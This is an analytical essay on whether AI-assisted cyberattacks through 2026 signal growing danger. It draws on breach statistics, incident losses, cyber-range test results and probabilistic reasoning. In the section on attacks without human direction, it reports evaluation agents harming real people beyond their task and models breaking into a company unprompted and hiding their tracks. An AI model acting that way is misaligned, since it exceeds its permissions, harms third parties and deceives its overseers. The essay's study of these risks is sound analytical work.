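Security firms have a commercial reason to mention AI, but their figures can show less growth than the public record. CrowdStrike warned in February 2026 that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*), while Miessler's list tripled between 2024 and 2025. The two use different definitions, but one would expect such a gap if publicity had grown faster than the attacks.

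Other changes make the counts understate growth. Anthropic's study probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing, because skilled attackers may avoid Claude knowing that Anthropic watches for misuse, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). If attackers are moving to open-weight models, as the ARTEX campaigns suggest some are, providers will see a shrinking share of AI misuse. Publication also takes time. Anthropic's September 2026 report included activity from the previous December, so the list for 2026 will keep growing well into 2027.

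A surge in attacks can reduce the number that get investigated. 佐々山 (2026), in *AIによるサイバー攻撃急増受け、被害者からの支援要請断るセキュリティ企業も*, relays a Reuters report that some security companies are turning victims away because they have received so many requests for help. Those victims may never learn how the attacker got in, let alone whether an AI agent carried out the attack.

These biases don't cancel out neatly, and nobody has measured any of them. The growth from 2023 to 2025 is probably overstated, since it starts from five cases of faked faces and voices. It is hard to say even whether the 2026 figure is too high or too low.

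### The missing denominator

No one knows how many attacks there are or how many of them involve AI, so it is impossible to say what share of attacks involve AI or how complete Miessler's list is.

Verizon's report is the best substitute for the first. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. More than 22,000 of them were confirmed breaches, in which someone obtained data they had no right to. Almost a hundred organisations contributed, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers.

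The 80 attacks listed for 2025 equal less than 0.4% of Verizon's breaches, but that is not the share of breaches that involved AI. Many of the 80 were not breaches, and most breaches that did involve AI would never have been listed. If attackers had used AI in one in ten of Verizon's breaches, that would be 2,200 cases, and the list would have included fewer than 4% of them.

Verizon's researchers doubted whether a victim would notice that an attacker had used AI, which is partly why they went to Anthropic for data. If a thief took the bank details of the dental wholesaler's customers, the wholesaler's records might show the warehouse manager logging in at two in the morning. Those records would look much the same whether the thief or an AI agent had found the old password.

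Figures for the share of attacks that involve AI therefore depend heavily on what counts as involvement. In October 2026, CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. That figure could easily be too low if "linked" includes using a chatbot to tidy up a ransom note. But if it means that AI agents carried out the break-in, nothing else in the public record comes close to supporting 84%.

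Verizon doesn't claim that its breaches are representative either. Its margin of error is under one percentage point, but that accounts only for chance, not for some kinds of breach being much more likely to reach its contributors. Verizon warns, for example, that ransomware may be overrepresented. Its record total also doesn't show that crime has grown, because the number depends on who contributes.

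Verizon can report the share of breaches that start with each method. If AI made one method of breaking in much more effective, that method should account for a growing share of breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in methods that Anthropic's banned users sought help with. Yet in Verizon's data it started about 16% of breaches, the same as the year before, and that share has barely changed for several years. Verizon infers that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. That is reasonable, though a steady share of a growing total would still mean more victims, and the data exclude fraud against individuals.

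The share of breaches that began with an exploited software flaw did grow, from 20% to 31% in a year, and overtook the share that began with stolen passwords for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), links the change to AI and says attackers now exploit known flaws within hours instead of months.

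The report offers a simpler explanation. The median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to fix than the year before, and took 43 days to fix them fully, up from 32. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. Slower repairs would have given attackers more openings with or without AI. AI may have contributed too, but breach data alone can't separate its effect from that of slower repairs.

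The larger problem is that Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the release of ARTEX and before all 79 of the 2026 attacks in which AI did attack work. Verizon notes that its data predate the latest models. Its 2026 report is a useful baseline for the period when most attackers used AI as an assistant, but it is almost no help in judging what agents have done since. The 2027 edition should be the first to cover most of 2026.

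A better count would start with the victims. Each year, a fixed group of incident-response firms could take a random sample of their cases, check them all for AI use by the same method, and publish the cases with and without evidence of it. They would still miss any AI use that left no trace. But a rise in their figures would be hard to attribute to publicity, and it would be possible for the first time to calculate the share of sampled attacks in which AI use was found.

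## How much damage AI-assisted attacks have done

The number of attacks does not show how much damage they did. Judging that damage also requires some idea of how much would be a catastrophe.

### Two thresholds for catastrophe

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident to which a model materially contributes. Only certain kinds of incident qualify, including cyberattacks that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

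OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for deciding which safeguards its models need, has a much higher threshold. The 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A loss that just met California's threshold would be less than 1% of that dollar amount.

California and OpenAI set their thresholds to decide what AI companies should do about future attacks, not to grade past ones. But they set them before the attacks of autumn 2026, so they could not have chosen them to suit the results.

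### Stolen records and ransom demands

Most of the damage described in Anthropic's September 2026 report is stolen data. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 took identity records from a North African agency, along with registry data on more than half a million companies. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

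This damage is hard to express in money, and Anthropic doesn't estimate what the victims lost. A bank can replace a stolen card number, but a stolen home address stays known to whoever has seen it. The people whose political opinions were in the records stolen by the hacktivist GTG-50029 may suffer for it years later.

Ransom demands are dollar figures, but only for what a criminal hopes to get. If all 17 of GTG-2002's possible victims had paid $500,000 each, the criminal would have made $8.5 million, less than 1% of California's threshold. GTG-50020 wanted at most $2.5 million for one victim's data.

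A victim's costs can be far greater than the ransom. In February 2024 criminals locked the systems of Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of $22 million and reported costs of about $3.1 billion for the year, roughly 140 times as much. The ratio was probably much lower for GTG-2002's victims, because the criminal did not lock their systems.

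### Systems entered and services disrupted

In November 2026 Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the country's first confirmed attacks using AI agents. The Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* reported that every attack the agency knew of had succeeded. Two days later, however, the agency's director, Florian Schütz, said in a broadcast interview that four of five attacks had succeeded. He said three of the five had targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, water and telecoms, and that two of those three had succeeded (Constantin 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*).

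Schütz said there had been no major outages. The agency has not named the victims, so outsiders cannot tell whether the intruders reached the machines that run a power station or only the office computers. Either would count as a break-in at an infrastructure operator, but intruders could cut power only from the machines that run the station.

The five cases are few, but they all arrived within days. According to the Swiss NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026), operators of critical infrastructure filed 200 mandatory reports of attacks in the first half of the year, or about eight a week. Three AI cases in about a week would be a noticeable share of those reports. The success rate of four in five is much less informative than the frequency, because organisations are more likely to notice and report attacks that worked.

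The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the British agency found some AI-assisted attacks since September had caused downtime on internet-connected services, while others had given attackers a foothold for later. In Canada, Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed "some data compromise" on federal networks after unauthorised activity that apparently involved AI tools, according to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026).

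Some attackers could have done damage but apparently chose not to. GTG-10007 got into a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them, but Anthropic doesn't report that it broke anything. Spies usually want to stay unnoticed, and thieves want a victim who can still pay. Because their restraint comes from these motives, it is weak evidence about how much damage someone with the same access could do if they wanted to cause harm.

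### India's unauthorised payments

India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned in November of AI-assisted attacks that had led to unauthorised payments at Indian banks, other financial companies and technology firms that handle government-linked payments. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) explains that the attackers generally changed business records or approval rules, rather than the payment software, and then let the ordinary payment process run.

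An attacker might replace a toothbrush manufacturer's bank details in the dental wholesaler's records with their own and wait for the monthly invoice. The wholesaler would approve the payment and send it through its system as usual, and might learn of the theft only when the manufacturer asked why it hadn't been paid.

CERT-In did not disclose the total. India's cybercrime centre described the transactions as "multi-crore". A crore is ten million rupees, very roughly $100,000, so the total could be a few hundred thousand dollars or many millions. Losses would have to reach roughly 10,000 crore to meet California's threshold, and CERT-In has published nothing to suggest losses of that size.

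CERT-In also found that agents had cut the time between first access and final harm from days to a few hours. For a bank, that leaves less time for somebody to notice a changed account number and stop the payment.

### Deaths and long outages

No public report appears to attribute a death to an AI-assisted attack, but such a link can take a long time to establish. Criminals attacked Synnovis, an NHS supplier, in June 2024, and a London hospital trust confirmed a year later that the disruption had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a blood test result. Nobody has linked that attack to AI. If one of the autumn 2026 attacks contributed to a death, the public might not know until late 2027, and investigators would still have to show that the attacker had used AI.

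AI's role in long outages is harder to rule out. If AI played even a minor part in 84% of ransomware attacks, as CBS News' headline may mean, it almost certainly contributed to some long outages.

Among attacks that AI agents largely carried out, the clearest case of a long interruption is ConnectWise's shutdown during the Storm-0940 attack. The shutdown did damage, but ConnectWise chose it, which makes it very different from an attacker destroying customers' backups.

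Attacks on physical equipment would be the most worrying. On 10 November the Swiss NCSC warned of successful attacks on refrigeration controls in Switzerland and elsewhere in Europe, but it did not link them to AI in its notice.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. This is the largest loss with any documented AI involvement, though AI use is confirmed in only one step of the theft.

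The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters story on the exchange's own investigation, traces the attack to June, when an engineer on the team that develops the wallets holding Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance discovered this and replaced the computer. In September another engineer interviewed for a job at a fake company, met its supposed chief executive by video, and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers. On 29 October they ran a script from one of those machines, and they were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft.

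Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hijacked tool was the only new part of the attack. He said the attackers' other methods, which were poisoned software, a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, did not require a model.

Segal is right that hackers used all of those methods before language models existed, but attackers can still use AI for them. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, which would have been useful for inventing an employer. That is a reasonable guess about the group's habits, but it doesn't show that the hackers used AI in this theft.

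Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents had carried out the attack, but thought its speed and the rapid movement of the money afterwards suggested some help from AI. Speed is weak evidence, because ordinary scripts are fast too. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the analysis firm Elliptic traced about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought the laundering was probably automated under human supervision rather than carried out by an AI agent.

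The FBI blames the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean group to which it also attributes a $1.4 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. North Korea denies the Binance theft. If the FBI is right, the thieves could already steal more than a billion dollars at a time.

The theft was large enough to meet California's threshold, even after recoveries. Binance's response led to about $2.85 billion being frozen, and SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026) describes a seizure that may include some of the same money. Subtracting both amounts in full would leave about $2.25 billion. But there is no evidence that a model acted without human oversight, so the theft would not meet California's definition based on what is known. The theft was also only about 3% of $200 billion, the lowest amount that "hundreds of billions" could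 mean.

Binance said two weeks later that it had replaced all the stolen assets, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*, so the company bore the loss instead of its customers. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI deputy director quoted by Greig, pointed to another harm, North Korea's use of stolen money to fund its weapons programme.

How much of the loss to attribute to AI depends on whether the attackers had another way into the two developers' computers. The AI tool may have saved them a few days if they had one, but otherwise the whole theft depended on it. Any total for losses from AI-assisted attacks will therefore either consist mostly of the Binance loss, the largest case, or leave it out, and a reader needs to know which before quoting the total.

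### Severe attacks without generative AI

No theft or break-in that investigators attribute mainly to AI agents has a published loss close to $1 billion. Several older attacks caused losses above that amount without any known use of a language model.

| Attack | How it worked | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Spread by itself through a flaw in Windows and locked files | Up to $4 billion |
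| NotPetya, 2017 | Entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread by itself and destroyed data | $10 billion |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Criminals used a stolen login where there was no second login check | $3.1 billion |

These estimates are not strictly comparable. The WannaCry figure is an early projection by the risk-modelling firm Cyence, and the NotPetya figure comes from the White House. UnitedHealth's figure leaves out what the attack cost the hospitals and pharmacies that couldn't get paid.

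WannaCry also disrupted medical care, although it was not aimed at hospitals. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that the NHS had cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million.

All three attacks exceeded California's $1 billion threshold, but none came close to OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions. NotPetya, which the White House called the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, did about a twentieth of the damage that OpenAI's definition requires. OpenAI's threshold is a poor test of whether AI is making attacks worse, because attacks could become ten times as destructive and still fall short of it.

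Comparing AI-run attacks with NotPetya and WannaCry is also somewhat biased against the view that the danger is growing. Those two are among the worst attacks in decades of hacking, while AI agents have been running intrusions for little more than a year. If attacks that cause more than $1 billion in losses happen only once every few years, a year without one from AI agents is roughly what we should expect.

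### Autonomy and harm

Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes", meaning that a highly autonomous attack can do little harm, and the reverse. The Binance thieves did enormous harm with little sign of autonomous AI. The Swiss attacks used AI agents but caused no major outage. WannaCry and NotPetya needed no AI to spread without anyone directing them once they were released.

The severity of the harm depends largely on what the victim has, who relies on it, and whether the attacker wants to steal or destroy. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if it involves both autonomy and harm. That requirement makes sense for a law about AI companies' responsibilities, but it would exclude a billion-dollar attack in which a person approved each step and AI did the rest.

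### Attempts, success and loss

The expected loss from a type of attack is the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the average loss per success. AI can change any of the three. The figures below are invented, and each attempt targets a different dental wholesaler.

| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Break-ins | Loss from each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves working by hand | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $200,000 | $4 million |
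| Thieves using AI agents | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | $200,000 | $60 million |
| The same, with smaller victims | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | $100,000 | $30 million |

With AI agents, the total loss rises fifteenfold, although no wholesaler loses more than before. The last row allows for Anthropic's prediction that cheaper attacks will make less profitable victims worth attacking. There, the average loss halves, but the total is still more than seven times the total without AI agents.

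Many smaller attacks could do the public far more damage even if the incremental reading is right about the worst single attack. At $200,000 each, 5,000 break-ins would cost $1 billion. California's definition would not count them, because it applies to single incidents.

Nobody can fill in the table with real numbers. Investigators rarely learn of attempts that fail early, and known success rates range from four in five in the Swiss case to Vapor Panda's nine confirmed break-ins among more than 200 targets. CERT-In has withheld the loss figures for India. The number of attempts has almost certainly risen, given how fast ARTEX spread, but total damage also depends on how many succeed. A tenfold increase in attempts would add no damage if the success rate fell by nine-tenths.

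### How a shared supplier changes the result

Suppose all 10,000 wholesalers keep their orders and customers' bank details with the same online service. Thieves now attack the service instead of individual wholesalers. Each year they have a 3% chance of getting in and doing $200,000 of damage to every wholesaler.

The expected loss is still $60 million a year (3% of 10,000, times $200,000), but that average doesn't show how much more the losses now vary from year to year. When the thieves attacked separately, nearly every year would have brought between 250 and 350 break-ins, costing $50 million to $70 million. With the shared service, 97 years in a hundred bring no loss, and the other three each bring a loss of $2 billion, twice California's threshold.

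The worst older attacks were so costly because many organizations depended on the same company or software. NotPetya got into businesses across Ukraine through a single accounting program, and American hospitals had few quick substitutes for Change Healthcare. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate using AI has already exploited the same kind of dependence, stealing data from thousands of one software company's customers. Widely used programming languages can create the same risk. In October 2026 researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites, and Global Rift reports that attackers moved to exploit them within hours.

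Simultaneous attacks can also do more damage to each victim than separate ones would. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that Sygnia, an Israeli incident-response firm, reached full capacity on 29 October, when clients in several countries called for help at once. A wholesaler that waits a week for an expert will probably lose another week of deliveries. The surge also overloaded some ransomware gangs, which may have spared a few victims.

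AI could make the largest single loss bigger by letting attackers reach more of a supplier's customers before the supplier closes the route, as ConnectWise did after two days. Suppose a human team needs a day to do $200,000 of damage to one wholesaler. In two days it can hit two wholesalers and do $400,000 of damage. A hundred AI agents working in parallel, each taking three hours per wholesaler, could hit 1,600 in the same two days and do $320 million of damage. The total is 800 times as large because the agents reach more wholesalers, even though the break-in at the supplier and the harm to each wholesaler are the same.

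## Whether the record points to catastrophe

The scenario of a hundred AI agents robbing 1,600 wholesalers through one supplier is still hypothetical. The incremental and growing-danger readings differ on whether to expect something like it.

The incremental reading mostly describes past attacks and the growing-danger reading mostly describes a trend, so they are hard to compare directly, and both could be right about 2026. They conflict when used to make forecasts. For example, they differ on whether, by the end of 2028, attackers will use AI to do clearly more damage in one attack than NotPetya did in 2017, which was about $10 billion. This is very unlikely under the incremental reading, but under the growing-danger reading it is a serious possibility that becomes likelier with each generation of models.

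### The argument for incremental change

The incremental argument has four premises:

1. Attackers who use AI rely on techniques that defenders already know.
2. People still choose the targets and decide what to do with the results.
3. AI makes an attack cheaper but leaves the payoff about the same.
4. Defenders have AI too, and can use it to fix flaws before attackers find them.

It concludes that AI will bring more attacks of the kinds organisations already suffer, but that the worst of them will be no more severe than before.

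Some of the best support for this argument comes from the companies that publish the most alarming cases. Anthropic conceded that "None of the operations in this report depended on some entirely novel technique". Google's John Hultquist said that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues" (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). CISA, which sells neither AI nor security products, reached the same conclusion about the attack frameworks.

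Nearly every published case involved familiar techniques, but a familiar technique can do enormous damage. WannaCry spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Someone could repeat it without a new technique if they could reach a great many unpatched machines at once.

Human control over targets limits the harm only if the humans want to limit it. An extortionist picks a dental wholesaler because it might pay, but the same framework would work for someone who wanted to wreck a water company.

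The premise that AI leaves payoffs "largely unchanged" is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's statement is about what attackers earn, not what victims lose. In the Change Healthcare attack, the victim's costs were about 140 times the ransom, and an attacker who wants to destroy something may not be after money.

Defenders have made real but uneven gains. Google's Chrome team can find and fix flaws faster than anyone could two years ago, but a wholesaler that has forgotten about its old ordering page won't fix the flaws in it.

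Together, the premises give good reason to think that the attacks of 2026 were old attacks done faster. But they do not establish a limit on the damage, because none of them concerns how much harm an old attack could do if someone carried it out fast enough against enough victims.

### The argument for growing danger

The rival argument has three premises:

1. Within a year, AI agents took over much more of the work of hacking, and their use spread from one state-sponsored group to attackers of every kind.
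2. Many attacks never happened because they needed too much skilled labour, and that labour is now cheap.
3. Attackers have barely begun to use the strongest models.

If all three are true, future attacks will come from more people with better tools, so the attacks so far are a poor guide to them.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. In September 2026, Anthropic found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anthropic advised readers to assume that anyone motivated to use these capabilities can get them.

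Google went further in November and announced that "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived", a stronger claim than its own scale supports. Google puts the threat at "Stage 5", at which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved, according to The Hill's *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (2026). Google also used the findings as advertising, in a post titled *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026).

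The slogan is based on a real discovery, the exposed server whose framework found and exploited flaws by itself. Matthews reports that its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had broken into.

The premise about labour explains a good deal about theft but much less about destruction. Governments have been the attackers best able to cause a disaster, and they have had skilled staff for years. They have probably held back for fear of retaliation, and making hacking easier does not remove that fear. It might weaken the fear, though, if investigators can no longer tell a government's work from a gang's.

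Cheap AI labour therefore matters most for people who want to do great harm but lack the staff. The hacking cases in Anthropic's report include thieves, spies and a hacktivist, but nobody who was clearly trying to cause mass destruction. Such people may exist, but the record contains little evidence of how many there are, and the argument that the danger is growing depends heavily on that number.

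Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos up to August 2026. This supports the third premise, but the models' safeguards may explain it, which would be reassuring. Anthropic says these safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful hacking tasks. If they are the reason, the danger depends on when attackers can get an equally capable model without such safeguards.

### What would tell the readings apart

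An observation favours one reading over the other only if it is more probable under that reading. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one reading is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. Multiplying someone's earlier odds between the two readings by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after the observation.

One attack of the right kind can be stronger evidence of growing danger than thousands of ordinary ones, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose someone starts by thinking the two readings equally likely. If a large rise in attacks is 95% likely on the growing-danger reading and 90% likely on the incremental one, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and seeing that rise should move the person from 50% to 51% in favour of growing danger. If a small gang using AI agents to wreck the control systems of several power companies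 is 20% likely on the growing-danger reading and 2% likely on the incremental one, the ratio is 10, and seeing that happen should move the person from 50% to 91%.

| Observation | Which reading predicts it | Seen by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| More attacks | Both | Very probably |
| Faster attacks | Both | Yes |
| Larger single losses | Growing danger | Not from attacks that AI agents ran |
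| Damage to industrial control systems | Growing danger | No confirmed case involving AI |
| Zero-days used at scale | Growing danger | No, only a few flaws on a few known victims |
| Attacks without human direction | Growing danger | Long stretches of attacks, and some accidents |
| Beginners beating good defences | Growing danger | Not in the published attacks |

The Binance theft does little to show which reading is right, although it looks like an exception on losses. The FBI's suspects had already stolen $1.4 billion at once without any known help from AI, and the size of a theft depends partly on how much the victim was holding.

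The record on control systems consists of one boast about home car chargers and some Swiss break-ins that caused no major outage. Russian hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015, before large language models existed, so another state doing the same with AI would be weak evidence that AI had made attackers more capable. It would be much stronger evidence if a criminal gang did it.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group found a zero-day that criminals meant to use on a mass scale, and Google may have stopped the attack in time. A near miss still counts as evidence, but criminal gangs such as the one behind Clop had zero-days before, so the plan is also not very surprising if AI is adding to the threat only incrementally.

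The clearest examples of attacks without human direction were not crimes, which makes this row the most awkward. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, going beyond their assigned task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools, and that the agents misused it in a small number of runs. The institute describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector.

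The Hill describes another incident, from July, in which OpenAI models broke into the technology company Hugging Face without being told to and covered their tracks. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over it.

Nobody asked for these attacks, so they are not misuse, and they don't show that criminals can launch an agent and leave it unsupervised. But they count against the incremental premise that a person always chooses the target.

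Most of the evidence that would point to growing danger is therefore missing. Its absence supports the view that the change is incremental, but how strongly depends on how soon such evidence could be expected to appear.

### Tests on simulated networks

Tests can show what a model could do for an attacker before any attacker has tried it. The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, called ranges, and has models try to break into them.

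In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The dental wholesaler would fit that description. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field already improving rapidly.

The early version finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version finished it in six of ten. It also beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten attempts. Damage to such systems is one of the outcomes expected under the growing-danger reading, so this result matters more than another success on an office network would.

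The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to build with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. It follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. Unlike earlier ranges, it was designed without a deliberate weak path for the model to find.

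The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models, which worked without human help and with their safeguards against hacking switched off. Constantin adds the times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
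| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the people who built the test had not expected a model to solve Zero Energy until the following year, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Models went from their first success against a weakly defended network to a perfect score against a well-defended one in eight months. This progress fits the view that the danger is growing, but it doesn't yet show a similar change in attackers.

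OpenAI had reached a similar judgement by September. Its *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The security company Irregular tested the same model on real software and hardware, where no examiner had arranged a solution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

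| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are the best published evidence that some targets remain out of reach. They are less reassuring because the difficulty labels don't match what models find difficult: both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

### Models that nobody can switch off

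OpenAI can refuse requests to its own models. When it tried to get past GPT-6 Astra's safeguards with test requests for forbidden hacking help, the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker can try again, but each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice.

Open-weight models offer no such chance, so their capabilities matter a great deal to the growing-danger argument. A developer could try to limit the danger by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data, but much of hacking consists of reading code, noticing mistakes and trying again after a failure, which a model also learns from ordinary programming. Anyone who downloads the weights can also restore some of what the developer left out by training the model further.

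The AI Security Institute has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it plans to test other companies'. In July it and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a complete exploit for a flaw it is given. Attackers need that skill to use a flaw before customers install the fix.

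A published Zero Energy result for the best open-weight model would be very useful. If the model failed every run, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, guarding the leading models would still delay attackers. If it succeeded, guarding them would no longer cause a delay, because attackers could use the open-weight model instead.

### Why a test is not an attack

Zero Energy had no security team, which is probably the biggest difference from a real attack. In a median run, a team would have had fifteen hours to notice the intruder, and today's agents are noisy. But real companies do not always notice intruders either. The intrusion that Unit 42 investigated took nearly ten hours and still ended in ransom negotiations.

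Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that an error in the set-up also gave the model a head start. Misconfigured systems are common in real companies too, so the error makes the test less controlled but not unrealistic.

All twelve successes were on one network. At the usual 95% confidence level, twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78% on that network. The result can't be used to estimate the rate on other networks, because a hospital with thirty-year-old equipment and a bank with its own security staff would each pose different problems.

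Gaining access to a system is also only part of doing harm. An attacker could steal research from Zero Energy, but it had no turbines to damage. To cause a long power cut, an attacker has to understand the machinery and stop people from restarting it. Cooling Tower simulates only a small part of that.

The institute's tests differ from real attacks most in motive. The institute told its models to break in, and they had no reason to stop. Real attackers have to want the result, and most of those on record wanted money or secrets.

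Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models' experimental behaviour was new to it. Attackers can also try many networks and need only a few attempts to succeed. A thousand attempts at $168 each would cost $168,000. If 99 in every 100 failed, the ten successful break-ins would have cost $16,800 each, less than a quarter of the smallest ransom that GTG-2002 usually demanded. A model could therefore be profitable for criminals even if it did far worse against real companies than it did against Zero Energy.

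So the tests support the claim that a capable model could make severe attacks possible. They do not show how often such attacks would succeed, or that anyone will attempt them.

### What a year without catastrophe shows

The absence of a catastrophe so far might be evidence that AI is not making hacking catastrophic, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the risk has been changing.

If the chance of an AI-enabled attack worse than NotPetya were a steady 5% each month, a year would pass without one only 54% of the time. No such attack happened in 2026, which is decent evidence that the risk is not already that high.

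If the monthly risk of catastrophe started at 0.1% and doubles every three months, a quiet first year was 96% likely. For someone who initially thought this scenario and the incremental reading equally likely, the quiet year should lower the probability of this scenario only from 50% to 49%. Yet in this scenario, the chance of a catastrophe in the second year is 53%.

Nobody knows the real starting risk or doubling time. The risk may not keep doubling, because defenders improve and a few attackers may already have had everything they needed. The example shows only that a year without a catastrophe can be nearly useless as evidence when the tools are changing quickly.

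They changed quickly in 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra only in November. Attackers have had very little time with models that can solve Zero Energy, and they have mostly faced safeguards when they tried to use these models.

People could use the same reasoning to explain away any number of quiet years, so those who hold the growing-danger reading should decide in advance when they would change their minds. On the doubling version, a second quiet year would be 47% likely and would bring the person who started at 50% down to 31%. The second year would be a much better test than the first, particularly if attackers had obtained an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy by then. Two years of free access to such a model without unusually severe attacks would be strong evidence that something other than skill and labour limits the damage.

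### How much evidence a precaution needs

Some people think a precaution is justified once there is a plausible mechanism for serious harm. Others want to see serious harm first.

A catastrophic cyberattack could happen as follows. An attacker gets a model about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, and connects it to a framework such as ARTEX. The agents break into a supplier that thousands of hospitals or power companies depend on. The attacker then destroys the customers' systems, instead of stealing from them, before the supplier can cut off the attacker's access.

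The mechanism is plausible, and the record supports several of its steps. Models have broken into a well-defended network in a test, hackers have used ARTEX on hundreds of organisations, and the attack through ConnectWise shows how attackers can reach many customers through one supplier. There is less evidence that an attacker would have access to such a model or want to cause destruction. The attackers behind NotPetya clearly did want to cause destruction, though, and the damage spread far beyond Ukraine.

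The record offers much weaker evidence to someone who asks for observed harm. The thefts and service interruptions so far are serious for the people affected, but none has been catastrophic, so anyone who requires catastrophic harm before acting has no reason to act yet.

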